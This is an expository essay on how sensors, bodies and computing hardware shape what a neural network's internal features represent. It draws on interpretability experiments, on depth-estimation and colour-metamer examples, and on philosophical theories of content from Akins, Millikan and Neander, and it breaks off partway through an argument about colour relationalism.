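# How the Content of a Learned Model's Features Depends on Its Sensors and Hardware

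## Features, content, and three ways content can depend on hardware

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, language models and many robot controllers are learned systems. Most are neural networks, which pass a list of input numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. Some numbers in the middle layers vary with recognisable things in the input, such as fur in a photograph or the language of a sentence, and researchers commonly say that the network represents those things.

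Every such system also gets its input through particular sensors and runs on particular hardware. A robot's camera has a particular lens, its arm has a certain length, and its calculations happen on a particular chip. Philosophers of perception have long asked how much of what people and animals represent comes from their own make-up, and the same question applies to networks. When activity inside a robot's controller rises as the robot faces a cup, that activity might represent a cup, a cup as the robot's lens renders it, or a cup that the robot's arm can reach. Choosing among these requires being clear about what "represent" means and what it is for content to depend on hardware.

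### Finding a feature

At any layer, the network's activity on one input is a list of numbers $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A *feature* is a direction in that space, a single unit (one of the $d$ numbers), or a larger pattern of activity that responds to some property of the input. In early work on image classifiers, researchers looked for single units that each responded to one property, such as red or vertical edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this simple picture became harder to defend as networks grew, and that many researchers now suppose each feature is a direction spread over many units, almost at right angles to the directions of other features.

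The usual way to look for one is with a linear readout, which researchers call a probe. They take a large set of inputs for which the property is already known, record $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is as close as possible to the known value. Then they test the formula on inputs that weren't used in the fitting. If it does well there, $h$ carries information about the property. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* formalises this as the mutual information $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. For a probe that outputs probabilities, the expected error (its cross-entropy loss) can't fall below the remaining uncertainty, so a low enough error guarantees that $h$ carries the information. A failed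 probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear formula misses.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete worked example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is difficult because the model receives text as tokens, which are whole-number codes for chunks of text, and the codes don't indicate how many characters the chunks contain. A linear probe on an early layer still recovered the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. But the probe's single direction slightly misrepresents the feature's shape, because the count lies on a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

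A readout shows only that an outside observer could get the information. To test whether the network uses it, one has to change the activity and observe the effect. Gurnee and colleagues took a passage whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activity for that count, and added the average activity for another count. The model's line breaks changed with the substituted count. When they erased the whole six-dimensional region, the damage was large only where the next token should have been a line break, as one would expect if the activity has the role the probe suggests.

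The same technique works to a limited extent on robot controllers. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes a test in which a robot arm carried a toy seal to a plate while the experimenters shifted features they had chosen for their meaning. These shifts changed the speed of the movements the controller commanded more than rewording the instruction did, while random shifts made hardly any difference. The robot executed only the unshifted commands during the speed test, so the test did not show whether the shifts would change its actual motion.

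A probe can recover information that has little effect on what a model does, so accurate probe results don't show that a controller follows instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four controllers that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Linear probes accurately recovered the newly named object from the controllers' internal activity. In simulation, however, the arm headed for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success rates for all four controllers, so the wording did affect their behavior, but it mostly didn't determine which object the arm picked up.

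### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of a network and for the thing in the input that it detects. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introductory essay on this confusion, collects examples of papers that describe features as parts of a network and, a few lines later, as dog snouts and curves that the network detects. Philosophers call the internal activity the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. On a paper map, the printed lines are vehicles and the streets are content. "Feature" here always means the vehicle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one vehicle is a position on a twisting curve. Its content is a number of characters, which has no twist. Facts about a vehicle, including that it is electrical activity in a chip, do not in general carry over to its content.

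Not every pattern of activity has content in this sense, although machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) reserves the word for internal states that stand for something else. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly has such a state, which stands for the temperature.

Harding adapts the usual requirements to language networks. The feature must carry information about the property. That information must be used by a *consumer*, a later process that uses the feature to guide what the system does. In a network, the consumer is typically the later layers. It must also be possible for the feature to be wrong. The line-counting feature meets this last requirement. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which in listings of code changes mark a place from which a new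 count might start. The attention that normally went back to the previous line break then went partly to the "@@", and the prediction of the next line break failed.

Most of the argument is about error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that a state can't misrepresent just by carrying information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain a related difficulty with a purely statistical notion of information. If a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, its activity perfectly indicates "face or socket", and there is no reason to call the response to a socket a mistake without considering what the response is for. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that use matters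 but drops the requirement of error. He requires instead that the information be exploitable, that exploiting it support robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and that the state play a causal part in that behaviour. He argues that accuracy and success don't always go together, since a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still serves a driver who stays on the highways. That seems right about success, but error is still possible, because the map is wrong about the side streets even if the driver never uses them.

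### Sensor, body and computing hardware

"Hardware" covers three kinds of parts with different roles. A *sensor* is whatever turns the world into the system's input, such as a microphone or a camera's lens and photosites (the light-sensitive spots on its chip), together with any fixed encoding that follows. By that definition, a language model's sensor includes the step that splits text into tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues call the token sequence the model's only "sensory" input. The *body* is the parts that a system moves or that carry it, with their sizes, masses and limits, such as a gripper arm that reaches 80 centimetres. The *computing hardware* is the physical device that does the calculations, such as a graphics processor in a data centre. A system may lack one of these. For example, an image classifier on a server has no body, and its sensors are the many cameras that other people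 used to take its photographs.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out a mathematical picture of a robot controller that helps to locate each part. A physical state $x$, which the controller never gets directly, produces an observation $o = h(x)$ (this $h$ is a function, not the list of activity above). The observation produces internal activity $\lambda(x)$, and the activity produces a course of action $u$. The action then changes the state:

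$$\dot{x} = f_0(x) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,u^i$$

Here $f_0$ is how things would drift without any command, each $f_i$ is the effect of one motor command, and $h$ is the sensor. The body affects the $f_i$, since the same command moves a heavy arm less than a light one, and $x$ can also include facts about the body, such as the robot's own position. None of the symbols represents the computing hardware, and all of them would stay the same on any chip that computed the same functions. That omission may not be harmless, since real chips differ in speed and in how they round numbers.

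### Shaping, fixing and inclusion

Hardware *shapes* features when it causes a system to learn some features and not others. It *fixes* content when it helps determine which property a feature represents, without being part of what the feature represents. It is *included* in content when the hardware, or the system that has it, is part of what the feature represents.

An ordinary glass thermometer illustrates the differences between these. When the air warms, the liquid in the bulb expands and climbs the tube, but the glass also expands a little, and the height of the column depends on both. Thicker glass would also make the column respond more slowly. The glass therefore shapes the readings, since with different glass the column would stand at different heights at some moments of the same day. The calibration, meaning the marks printed along the tube, fixes what a reading means. With Celsius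 marks, "20" means 20 °C, but with Fahrenheit marks on the same tube it would mean about −7 °C. The reading itself is about the air. A Celsius reading of "20" is correct if the air is at 20 °C and incorrect otherwise, and this condition includes nothing about the glass or the marks.

The case is harder if the thermometer hangs in direct sun, where the bulb gets hotter than the air and the column reads 31 while the air is at 20. The column follows the bulb's temperature more closely than the air's, so someone who went by information alone should call the reading correct, as a reading of the bulb. People call it wrong because they use thermometers to find out about the air. Inclusion requires a different instrument, such as a strip on the tube that turns red when the glass is about to crack. If the strip turned red on sound glass, that would be an error about the glass.

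The same distinctions apply inside a network. Suppose an engineer trains a controller with one camera and then fits a wider lens, which makes everything look smaller in the image. A feature that used to respond to cups half a metre away now responds to closer cups. If the feature's content is whatever it currently tracks, it now represents the closer distance. If its content depends on what training set it up to do, it still represents half a metre and is now wrong. Theories of biological function, whose stock example is the frog's prey detector, give the second kind of answer. A lens helps determine the content in both cases, the new lens in the first and the old lens in the second, but the feature represents the distance of a cup rather than anything about a lens.

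The thesis that "the content depends on the sensor" is too ambiguous to argue over as it stands, because it has three possible meanings. The first is that a different sensor would have led the system to learn different features, which is almost always true. A system's body can also influence which features it learns, sometimes by making one unnecessary. Baker and colleagues point out that a robot whose legs suit many kinds of ground may not need to represent the ground's texture at all. The second meaning is that the sensor helps determine which property a given feature represents, and the extent to which this is true depends on one's theory of content. The third is that the feature is partly about the sensor, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

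The line-counting example shows that the weakest reading gives little support to the strongest. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates its position in the line by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. A model that took in text one character at a time would presumably not need this correction, so the token encoding has shaped the mechanism in some detail. But the feature still represents the number of characters in the line, not the number of tokens.

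If the same network were trained twice with different cameras and learned different features, that would establish shaping. If a probe could identify the camera from the network's activity, that would establish that the activity carries a *trace* of the camera, roughly as Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works. It takes a further test to show that a trace represents anything, and neither result would establish inclusion.

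Three questions follow, one of which is what a system can represent about itself. A robot's arm appears in its camera images and in the readings from its joints. Without a mirror, the camera's lens never appears in the images, though it affects all of them, so the network can learn about the lens only from those effects.

Another way involves relational content, which attributes a relation between a thing and the perceiver. The standard example is "within reach". Whether a cup 70 centimetres away is within reach depends on the length of the perceiver's arm, but it seems possible to represent the cup as reachable without representing any length, much as a child can see that a shelf is too high without knowing her own height. If that is right, such content includes the perceiver but not the perceiver's measurements. It is disputed whether anyone can state this content without mentioning those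 measurements.

The last question is which artificial systems these accounts fit. Philosophers developed them with animals in mind, which each have one body and act from where they are. The accounts seem to fit a robot with one camera and one arm fairly well, but they seem a poor fit for an image classifier trained on photographs from thousands of cameras, since nothing is within its reach.

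## What a sensor lets a feature tell apart

A network's features respond to the world only through its sensor. Let $x$ be the scene in front of the sensor, $S(x)$ the resulting reading, and $f$ the function that turns the reading into a feature's activity, $f(S(x))$. If two scenes $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the same reading, then $f(S(x_1)) = f(S(x_2))$ for any $f$, so neither more training nor a larger network can make the feature tell them apart. The same limit applies to mutual information, the measure Harding uses. A feature carries at most as much information about a property $Z$ as the reading does, or $I(Z; f(S(x))) \le I(Z; S(x))$.

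$S(x)$ must include everything that enters the system. If a robot takes several pictures as it moves, $S(x)$ is the whole series, and two scenes that match in one picture may differ in the next. If an engineer types in the camera's focal length, that number is also part of $S(x)$. A feature can also respond in the same way to scenes with different readings, so the converse of the result is false. A feature for cats is useful because it responds in the same way to many different readings, so a network merges far more inputs than its sensor does.

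### Lights that match for one sensor and not for another

Colour is the simplest case. Divide the spectrum into bands and write a light as the list $r$ of its energies in those bands. Each kind of photosite in a camera adds up the energies with its own weights, so the reading is

$$c = Wr$$

where the matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each kind of photosite. Two lights $r$ and $r'$ give the same reading exactly when $W(r - r') = 0$. Physically different stimuli to which a sensor responds in the same way are *metamers* of that sensor. In the linear case, then, one gets a light's metamers by adding vectors that $W$ sends to zero.

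There are usually many such vectors. Sharma and Trussell, in *Digital Color Imaging*, use the same equation for the human eye, with its three kinds of colour receptor. They put the visible range at 360 to 830 nanometres and consider one sample every 10 nanometres accurate enough for most colours. That makes 48 numbers, which the eye reduces to three, so the differences it doesn't register fill a space of 45 dimensions. Colour screens depend on this when they match the yellow of a lemon with a mixture of red and green light whose spectrum is quite unlike the lemon's. Eyes with a different number of receptor types have different metamers. *What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?* (2026) shows that for an eye with two types, many mixtures of white light and a single wavelength match any given light, while for an eye with more than three types, often no such mixture matches exactly.

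An invented example with only four bands makes it possible to compare two sensors. Sensor A adds bands 1 and 2, and separately adds bands 3 and 4. Sensor B adds bands 1 and 3, and separately adds bands 2 and 4:

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Light | Reading of sensor A | Reading of sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 2) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
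| (1, 3, 2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 5) |
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | (6, 2) | (5, 3) |

The lights (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 2) are metamers of sensor A because $W_A$ sends their difference, (2, −2, 0, 0), to zero. No feature in a network behind sensor A can therefore respond to one and not the other, but a feature behind sensor B easily can. The lights (3, 1, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 1, 1) are metamers of sensor B but not of sensor A, so only a feature behind sensor A can tell them apart.

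Only some sensors can be ranked from coarse to fine. A sensor that measured bands 3 and 4 separately, but still added bands 1 and 2, would be finer than A, because any two lights that match for it also match for A. In mathematical terms, its classes of matching lights refine A's. Neither A's classes nor B's refine the other's, so neither sensor is finer. Putting both on one robot would remove some metamers but not all. The robot would get four numbers, but only three would be independent, because A's two numbers and B's two numbers both add up to the light's total energy. The lights (3, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3, 1), for example, would still match.

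The algebra overstates how many metamers a light has because, as Sharma and Trussell point out, no real light has negative energy at any wavelength. Moving energy between bands 1 and 2 of the light (3, 1, 2, 2) doesn't change A's reading, but band 2 has only one unit to lose. Complete darkness has no metamers for either sensor.

A camera's reading of a surface depends on the lamp as well as the sensor. *Spherical sampling methods for the calculation of metamer mismatch volumes* (2019) treats the illumination and the sensor's sensitivities as a single "colour system", because they affect the reading only through their product. Suppose one fabric reflects the fractions (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) of the light in the four bands and another reflects (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). In even light, sensor A gives the same reading for both. If the lamp is only half as strong in band 2, A's first number is 0.7 for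 the first fabric and 0.5 for the second.

*Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (2024) examines networks designed to recover a full spectrum from an ordinary colour photograph. Its analysis indicates that lens aberrations can help these networks, because the aberrations leave different traces in the image for lights that would otherwise match. A camera's metamers therefore depend on its lens as well as its photosites.

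### Distance in a single image

A similar ambiguity affects distance. In an ideal pinhole camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has an image of height

$$h = \frac{FH}{Z}$$

where $F$ is the focal length, measured in pixels. If a car 1.5 metres tall spans 50 pixels and $F$ is 1000, the car is 1000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 metres away. If $F$ is 500, it is 15 metres away.

*Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) states that multiplying the focal length and all distances along the camera's axis by the same number leaves the image unchanged. If a car 4 metres long has its front 30 metres from the long lens, its back is at 34 metres. In the matching scene for the short lens, which has half the focal length, the front is at 15 metres and the back at 17, so the car is only 2 metres long. An ordinary car with its front 15 metres from the short lens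 would look slightly different, because its back would span about 39 pixels instead of 44. A network can therefore in principle estimate the focal length from the proportions of familiar objects, provided that no real cars are half the usual length.

Even when the focal length is known, scale remains ambiguous, because shrinking a whole scene, including its distances, doesn't change its image either. With $F$ at 1000, a model car 15 centimetres tall and 3 metres away also spans 50 pixels. Unlike a pinhole, a real lens blurs anything away from the distance it is focused on, and the blur depends on absolute distance. *DfD-GS* (2026) therefore adds this blur as a cue.

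There is also a way to estimate distance without knowing an object's size. If the ground is flat, the camera is at height $C$, and the object touches the ground $d$ pixels below the horizon in the image, then

$$Z = \frac{FC}{d}$$

With $F$ at 1000, a camera 1.5 metres up and a contact point 50 pixels below the horizon, the distance is again 30 metres. On a truck with its camera 3 metres up, the same 50 pixels would mean 60 metres. If the first camera tips upwards by a little over half a degree, everything in the image moves down by about 10 pixels, and calculating the distance from the horizon's usual row would give 25 metres instead of 30. The size cue therefore requires the focal length, while the ground cue also requires the camera's height and pitch. For this reason, *GVDepth* (2024), a depth model for ground vehicles, handles the two cues separately.

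### Which cues depth networks have used

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which of these cues four early depth networks relied on. They used KITTI, a collection of driving images from a camera fixed rigidly to a car. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of some images and pasted them into others as if at one to three times the original distance. In one set of images they shrank the object and moved it up towards the horizon, as happens when a real object is farther away. In a second set they only moved it, and in a third they only shrank it.

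When objects were both moved and shrunk, three of the four networks estimated their distance roughly correctly. When objects were only moved, all four could still roughly estimate the distance, though three overestimated it and one underestimated it. When objects were only shrunk, none of the networks' estimates changed. Apparent size would have been a usable cue, because most objects in KITTI belong to a few classes of fairly constant size. The sensor provided both cues, but training led the networks to use only position on its own.

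Since the ground cue depends on camera pitch, van Dijk and de Croon also checked whether the networks corrected for it. They cropped each image at different heights, which imitates tipping the camera by two or three degrees, and compared how far the horizon moved in the network's depth map with how far it moved in the image. Full correction would give a slope of 1 and no correction a slope of 0. All four networks fell in between. For MonoDepth, the preprint of the study gives a slope of 0.71 for the cropped images and 0.60 for the natural variation in uncropped images. The estimated distances to obstacles changed with the crop, although the obstacles hadn't moved. When they tilted the crops by up to 10 degrees to imitate roll, every network underestimated the tilt.

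These experiments measured only outputs, so they don't show which internal features carried the partial correction. They also used only early networks and one kind of scene. But *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in vision-language models, which partly treat "higher in the image" as "farther away" when answering questions about depth.

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained systems to locate vehicles in three dimensions from a single image, using simulated scenes with the camera at the height of a passenger car. They then tested them with the camera 0.70 metres lower or 0.76 metres higher. On a strict test of whether the estimated boxes overlapped the real ones, the score of a detector called GUP Net fell from 53.8 to 9.5 with the lower camera and to 7.2 with the higher one. The distance errors were in the directions that geometry predicts. A higher camera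 makes a vehicle appear lower in the image, as a closer vehicle would at the original height, and the detector underestimated distances by 0.63 metres on average. With the lower camera it overestimated them by 0.53 metres.

To compensate, Kumar and colleagues average the detector's estimate with one computed from the ground formula with the new height. They measured errors of the opposite sign in the ground estimate and offer a proof that it must err that way, but the proof drops a term that isn't small. The formula is exact when the height and contact point are right, so the errors must come from something else, perhaps misplaced contact points.

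Failures like these are easy to confuse with the limits of a sensor. Turning a camera on its side loses almost no information, since software could turn the picture back. Yet Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, found that the average relative error of Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model, rose from 9.6% on level images to 10.9% with up to 15 degrees of roll and 12.7% with up to 90. They attribute this to training photographs, which people nearly always take level. After they fine-tuned the model with extra tasks whose answers don't change when the image turns, the error was 9.9% on level images and 10.6% with up to 90 degrees of roll. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes* (2021) had likewise found that networks trained on tilted images kept their performance across the range of tilts. The readings already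 contained the information, but the models needed different training to form features that used it. No training could produce features that tell apart two lights that are metamers, because the sensor gives the same reading for both.

### How recent models take account of the camera

Recent depth models aim to give distances in metres for photographs from almost any camera, so they have to deal with focal length. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared eleven of these models in *What the Averages Hide* and described how each does this.

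*Metric3D* (2023) introduced a method that can leave the focal length out of the network altogether. The network estimates how far away things would be if the camera had a standard focal length, and a final step converts the result. In *Metric3Dv2* (2024) the standard is 1000 pixels, so the final step multiplies by $F/1000$. If the images are the same, the network's output for the 50-pixel car is 30 with either lens, and the final step turns it into 15 for the shorter lens. Only this final step distinguishes the two cases, so no feature inside the network does. DepthVLM, another of the eleven, resizes the photograph before it enters the network. It would enlarge the short lens's image to twice the size, so that the car spans 100 pixels, and the network's features could then differ between the cases. Both methods make the same geometrical correction, but a researcher looking for distance features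 in these two networks should expect to find different things.

Other models use information about the camera at different stages. UniDepthV2 and UniK3D calculate the direction each pixel points and feed these directions to the part of the network that estimates depth. Without the camera's parameters, another part of the network estimates the directions from the image. *DAPM* (2026), a model for drones, takes as input a map of what the distances would be if the ground were flat, calculated from the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view. MoGe-2 and related models first estimate the scene's shape, then solve for the focal length that would project it onto the right pixels. A separate part of the network estimates the scene's overall size.

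Correct parameters do help. Seven of the eleven models can run with or without them, and when Jiang, Luo and colleagues supplied them, the average share of pixels within 25% of the true distance rose in all seven, by 1.8 to 13.5 percentage points. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the focal length in computer-generated scenes and moved the virtual camera so that an object stayed about the same size in the image. This is close to the comparison between the two lenses above. Across nine models, accuracy varied about three times as much under this change as under changes of lighting, even though the scoring first corrected each estimate's overall scale and offset.

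Even when the focal length is right, a real car and a model car can look the same in an image, and the remaining errors are consistent with this ambiguity. Jiang, Luo and colleagues counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels were within 25% of the true distance. The best result still had a failure rate of 7.7%, and in 78.8% of all failures the scene's shape was right and only its scale was wrong. In paired images of a table, the average failure rate was 30% with objects on it and 49% without. All eleven models underestimated the distance to boards with printed patterns, typically by a factor of about two. A printed pattern can be any size, so it is a poor guide to scale, but the boards with and without patterns were recorded separately, and something else may have differed between the recordings. The table images are better evidence that these models' distance estimates depend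 largely on learned expectations about how big things are.

*FoundationGeo* (2026) attributes more of the failure to focal lengths that are rare in the training data. It rendered the same scenes with one focal length or with many, and models fine-tuned on the varied set did better on new datasets. Jiang, Luo and colleagues reply that a wrong estimate of the focal length can't be the whole explanation, because models that receive the true value still fail. DA3METRIC, for example, failed on 91% of the table images that were hard for other models and on 9% of the rest. The two findings are compatible, since a model can receive the correct focal length and still have had too little training on similar cameras.

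### What the limit leaves open

A feature can represent something even if its sensor sometimes responds the same way to something else. Otherwise, features could never be in error. A feature that responds to the 50-pixel car may represent something as 30 metres away and be wrong about the model car. But it can't be right about both cars if their images are identical, because the activity is then identical too, and the two cars are at different distances.

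How much this matters depends on the surroundings. Suppose ripe fruit reflects the light (3, 1, 2, 2) and nothing else nearby gives the same reading on sensor A. A feature behind A could then indicate ripe fruit perfectly. But if unripe fruit is equally common and reflects (1, 3, 2, 2), both produce the reading (4, 4) on A, which then gives no information about ripeness. In that case it is hard to see what would make any feature behind A a feature for ripeness. Sensor B would distinguish the two kinds of fruit. Some properties are available through either sensor, such as the total energy of the light, which is the sum of the two numbers in each sensor's reading.

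Within these limits, several contents usually remain possible. For example, a network on a car with a camera 1.5 metres above the road might have a feature that responds when an object meets the ground 50 pixels below the horizon. The feature might represent the object as 30 metres away, as 20 camera heights away, or as being at a certain place in the image. On that car, on flat ground, all three are true. If an engineer moves the camera to a truck, 3 metres above the road, the feature responds in the same way when the object is 60 metres away. "30 metres away" is then false, but the other two are still true. The optics are the same whichever content the feature has, so its content has to depend on something else, such as what training shaped the feature to do or how the rest of the system uses it. If a braking controller uses the feature to start braking a set number of metres from an object,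 the truck will start braking at twice the intended distance, which is a reason to say that the feature represents metres and is wrong on the truck.

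## Whether sensory features describe the world or the perceiver

The feature in the car that responds to an object 50 pixels below the horizon could represent a distance in metres or a distance in camera heights. Animal senses can be ambiguous in a similar way. When a cold wind blows on someone's arm, certain nerves in the skin become more active, and their activity might represent the temperature of the air, the temperature of the skin, or that the arm is losing heat too fast. The temperature of the air doesn't depend on who is standing in it, but what counts as "too fast" depends on the person's body.

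### Akins's argument from the temperature sense

Akins's *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* (1996) uses the temperature sense to attack what she calls the traditional view, that the senses work like measuring instruments and thoughts get their subject matter from the measurements. *What is Represented in the Brain?*, a set of UC San Diego lecture slides on her argument, lists three assumptions of this view. A sensory signal must correlate reliably with what it represents. The signals must preserve relations among the things they represent, such as which of two temperatures is higher. And the sense must be "servile", meaning that it passes on what is there without interpreting it. Akins makes the first requirement very strict, in a passage quoted in van Westen's *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (2023), where an informative signal must occur "when and only when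 a particular stimulus" is present.

Her next premise is that the temperature sense fails all of these requirements. The skin has separate receptors for warmth, cold, painful heat and painful cold. Cold receptors fire fastest when the skin is at a steady 20 to 30 °C, and hardly at all below 17 °C or above 40 °C. Warm receptors become active at about 30 °C, peak at 40 to 43 °C, and fire very little above 50 °C. Since the firing rate of both types rises and then falls as temperature increases, a receptor can fire at the same rate at two different temperatures. For example, a cold receptor may fire slowly at either 18 °C or 38 °C.

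The receptors also respond to changes in temperature. Sudden cooling causes a burst of firing in cold receptors, which dies down even if the skin stays at its new temperature, and warming suppresses them for a while. Warm receptors do the reverse. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

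The number of temperature receptors and the ratio of warm to cold ones vary across the body. *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment, 2016) gives the example of a person slowly getting into a tank of cold water. The soles of the feet and the abdomen cool by the same amount, but they don't feel equally cold.

Akins describes this arrangement as "one solution to man's various thermal needs" rather than as a bad thermometer. A rapid change of temperature can be dangerous from any starting point, so it helps that the receptors overreact to change. It also helps that the head and trunk are more sensitive than the feet, since they hold the organs that most need a steady temperature. She calls senses like this *narcissistic* because their signals track how conditions affect the organism. A signal from the scalp would mean something closer to "too cold up here" than to "12 °C".

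### Whether narcissistic signals are about anything

This argument could support the weaker conclusion that the signals represent how things matter to the organism, which would be a case of inclusion, or the stronger conclusion that the signals may not be about anything. The San Diego slides show that Akins wavers between the two. In one passage she writes that even simple actions need information in "diverse representational schemes", but elsewhere she calls sensory systems "nonrepresentational".

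The stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the facts about receptors. A signal that means "too cold up here" has content and can be false, for example when menthol makes cold receptors fire in warm skin. The requirement that a signal occur when and only when its stimulus is present is also too strict because, like Dretske's notion of information, it doesn't allow a signal to be wrong. As van Westen points out, perfect correlations probably don't exist in biology, and an imperfect one still carries information that an animal can use.

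Akins also argues from the stretch sensors in muscles. The nervous system keeps adjusting their sensitivity as a muscle extends or contracts, so a given firing rate doesn't correspond to any fixed length. A good answer, given in the slides, is that whatever uses the signal can also respond to the adjustment. Similarly, many cameras change their exposure automatically, so the same pixel value can come from a dim surface or a bright one, but software that has the exposure setting can still work out the brightness.

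The temperature sense also probably correlates better with temperature than Akins supposes. A cold receptor can respond identically at 18 °C and 38 °C, which makes the two temperatures like metamers, but the warm receptors' activity differs: they are nearly silent at 18 °C and active at 38 °C. Akins anticipated this reply and objected that the brain would have to add the warm and cold signals, and that the sum would depend on the local ratio of receptors, which the brain probably has no information about. But adding may be unnecessary. Van Westen cites experiments on mice in which warming excited one population of nerve fibres and silenced another. Mice that lacked a receptor molecule for cold also lacked the fibres that warmth silences, and they couldn't perceive warmth. A brain that used this pattern of excitation and silencing could distinguish warm from cool without weighting the signals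 by the local ratio.

Van Westen thinks that the thermal sense represents temperature after all, and that its exaggerated response to change is an early warning of the temperature to come. He admits that his view doesn't fit well with the fact that a large warm object feels hotter than a small one at the same temperature, as if the nervous system added up the signals over the area. A rival theory, that the sense represents the rate at which heat flows between the skin and its surroundings, explains this more simply. It would also explain why steel feels colder than wood in the same room. Heat flow is a relation between the world and the perceiver's skin, but it has nothing to do with the perceiver's needs, so signals could concern the body without being narcissistic in Akins's sense.

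Ruth Millikan's theory of representation offers a more general reply to Akins, who wants to ask what a sense does instead of what it detects. On Millikan's theory, the main job of a sense is to start and steer behaviour, such as moving into the shade. This helps an animal only if the behaviour depends on conditions outside the sense, since a signal that sent the animal into the shade whatever the weather would be useless. The theory holds that a signal represents the conditions under which the behaviour succeeds, so asking what a sense does also means asking what its signals represent.

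This convincingly answers the stronger conclusion but does not refute the weaker one. Shivering, for instance, succeeds if the body is losing too much heat. If the success of the behaviour determines the signal's content, a signal that triggers shivering may well be about the body.

### The frog and its flies

The standard example for testing theories of biological function is a frog that catches flies. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond strongly to small, dark, moving things, and when these cells fire, the frog snaps at the thing with its tongue. Where frogs evolved, such things were often insects. But a frog will also snap at a small pellet that someone rolls past it. The question is whether the frog's visual system has made a mistake about the pellet.

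Millikan's theory is *consumer-based*, meaning that what a signal represents depends on what the system using it needs to perform its function. In a frog, the visual signal that triggers a snap is used by the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows the catch. The function of that machinery is to feed the frog, and it can do so in the way that helped the frog's ancestors only if there is food in front of the frog. The signal therefore represents frog food, and it is false when the frog snaps at an inedible pellet.

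Karen Neander's theory is *producer-based*, meaning that what a signal represents depends on the process that makes it. The signal represents the property that the visual system has the function of responding to. The frog's cells respond to size, darkness and movement. Nothing about a fly's nutritional value reaches the eye, so it can't cause the cells to fire. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, which is true of the pellet. The frog's visual system has worked correctly, even though the frog wastes its effort.

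Millikan can argue from evolutionary history that frogs kept these cells because some of the things that triggered them were food, since catching things that were merely small, dark and moving would not have fed them. Neander can argue from biological practice that explaining how the frog's visual system works requires knowing what its cells respond to, and that calling that property "food" makes it hard to see how an eye could detect it. The disagreement is quite possibly less deep than it looks, because food explains the purpose of the frog's snapping, while size and movement explain how the frog manages it.

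The theories differ in whether the content mentions the frog. "Small, dark and moving" describes only the fly, although "small" would depend on the frog's viewpoint if the cells responded to the angle an object fills in the eye. "Frog food" seems to mention the frog if it means "something that will nourish me", since an insect may nourish a frog and poison a bird. But it might just pick out the kinds of insect that frogs can digest, in which case the frog's stomach helps determine the content without being part of it.

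Both kinds of theory can also be applied to the braking controller from the earlier example. If the controller's job is to stop the vehicle in time, the feature's content on a consumer-based theory might be "too close to stop safely", which depends on the vehicle's brakes and mass. On a producer-based theory, the content depends on what training made the feature respond to, and would more likely be a distance or a position in the image. The choice of theory can therefore determine whether the same system's body affects the content of its features.

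### The argument from variation in colour

Colour looks like a better case for the traditional view than temperature, because colours seem to belong to surfaces. Colour relationalism denies this. It holds that nothing is simply green, and that things are green for a certain perceiver in certain viewing conditions. Cohen, in *Redder and Realer*, defends relationalism with an argument that has four steps:

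1. The same surface produces different colour experiences in different people, and in one person at different times, and each experience represents the surface's colour.
2. It is hard to see what could make just one of these experiences correct, except an arbitrary choice.
3. We should avoid arbitrary choices where we can, so it is better to hold that the experiences can all be correct.
4. The best explanation of how they can all be correct is that colours are relations to perceivers and conditions.

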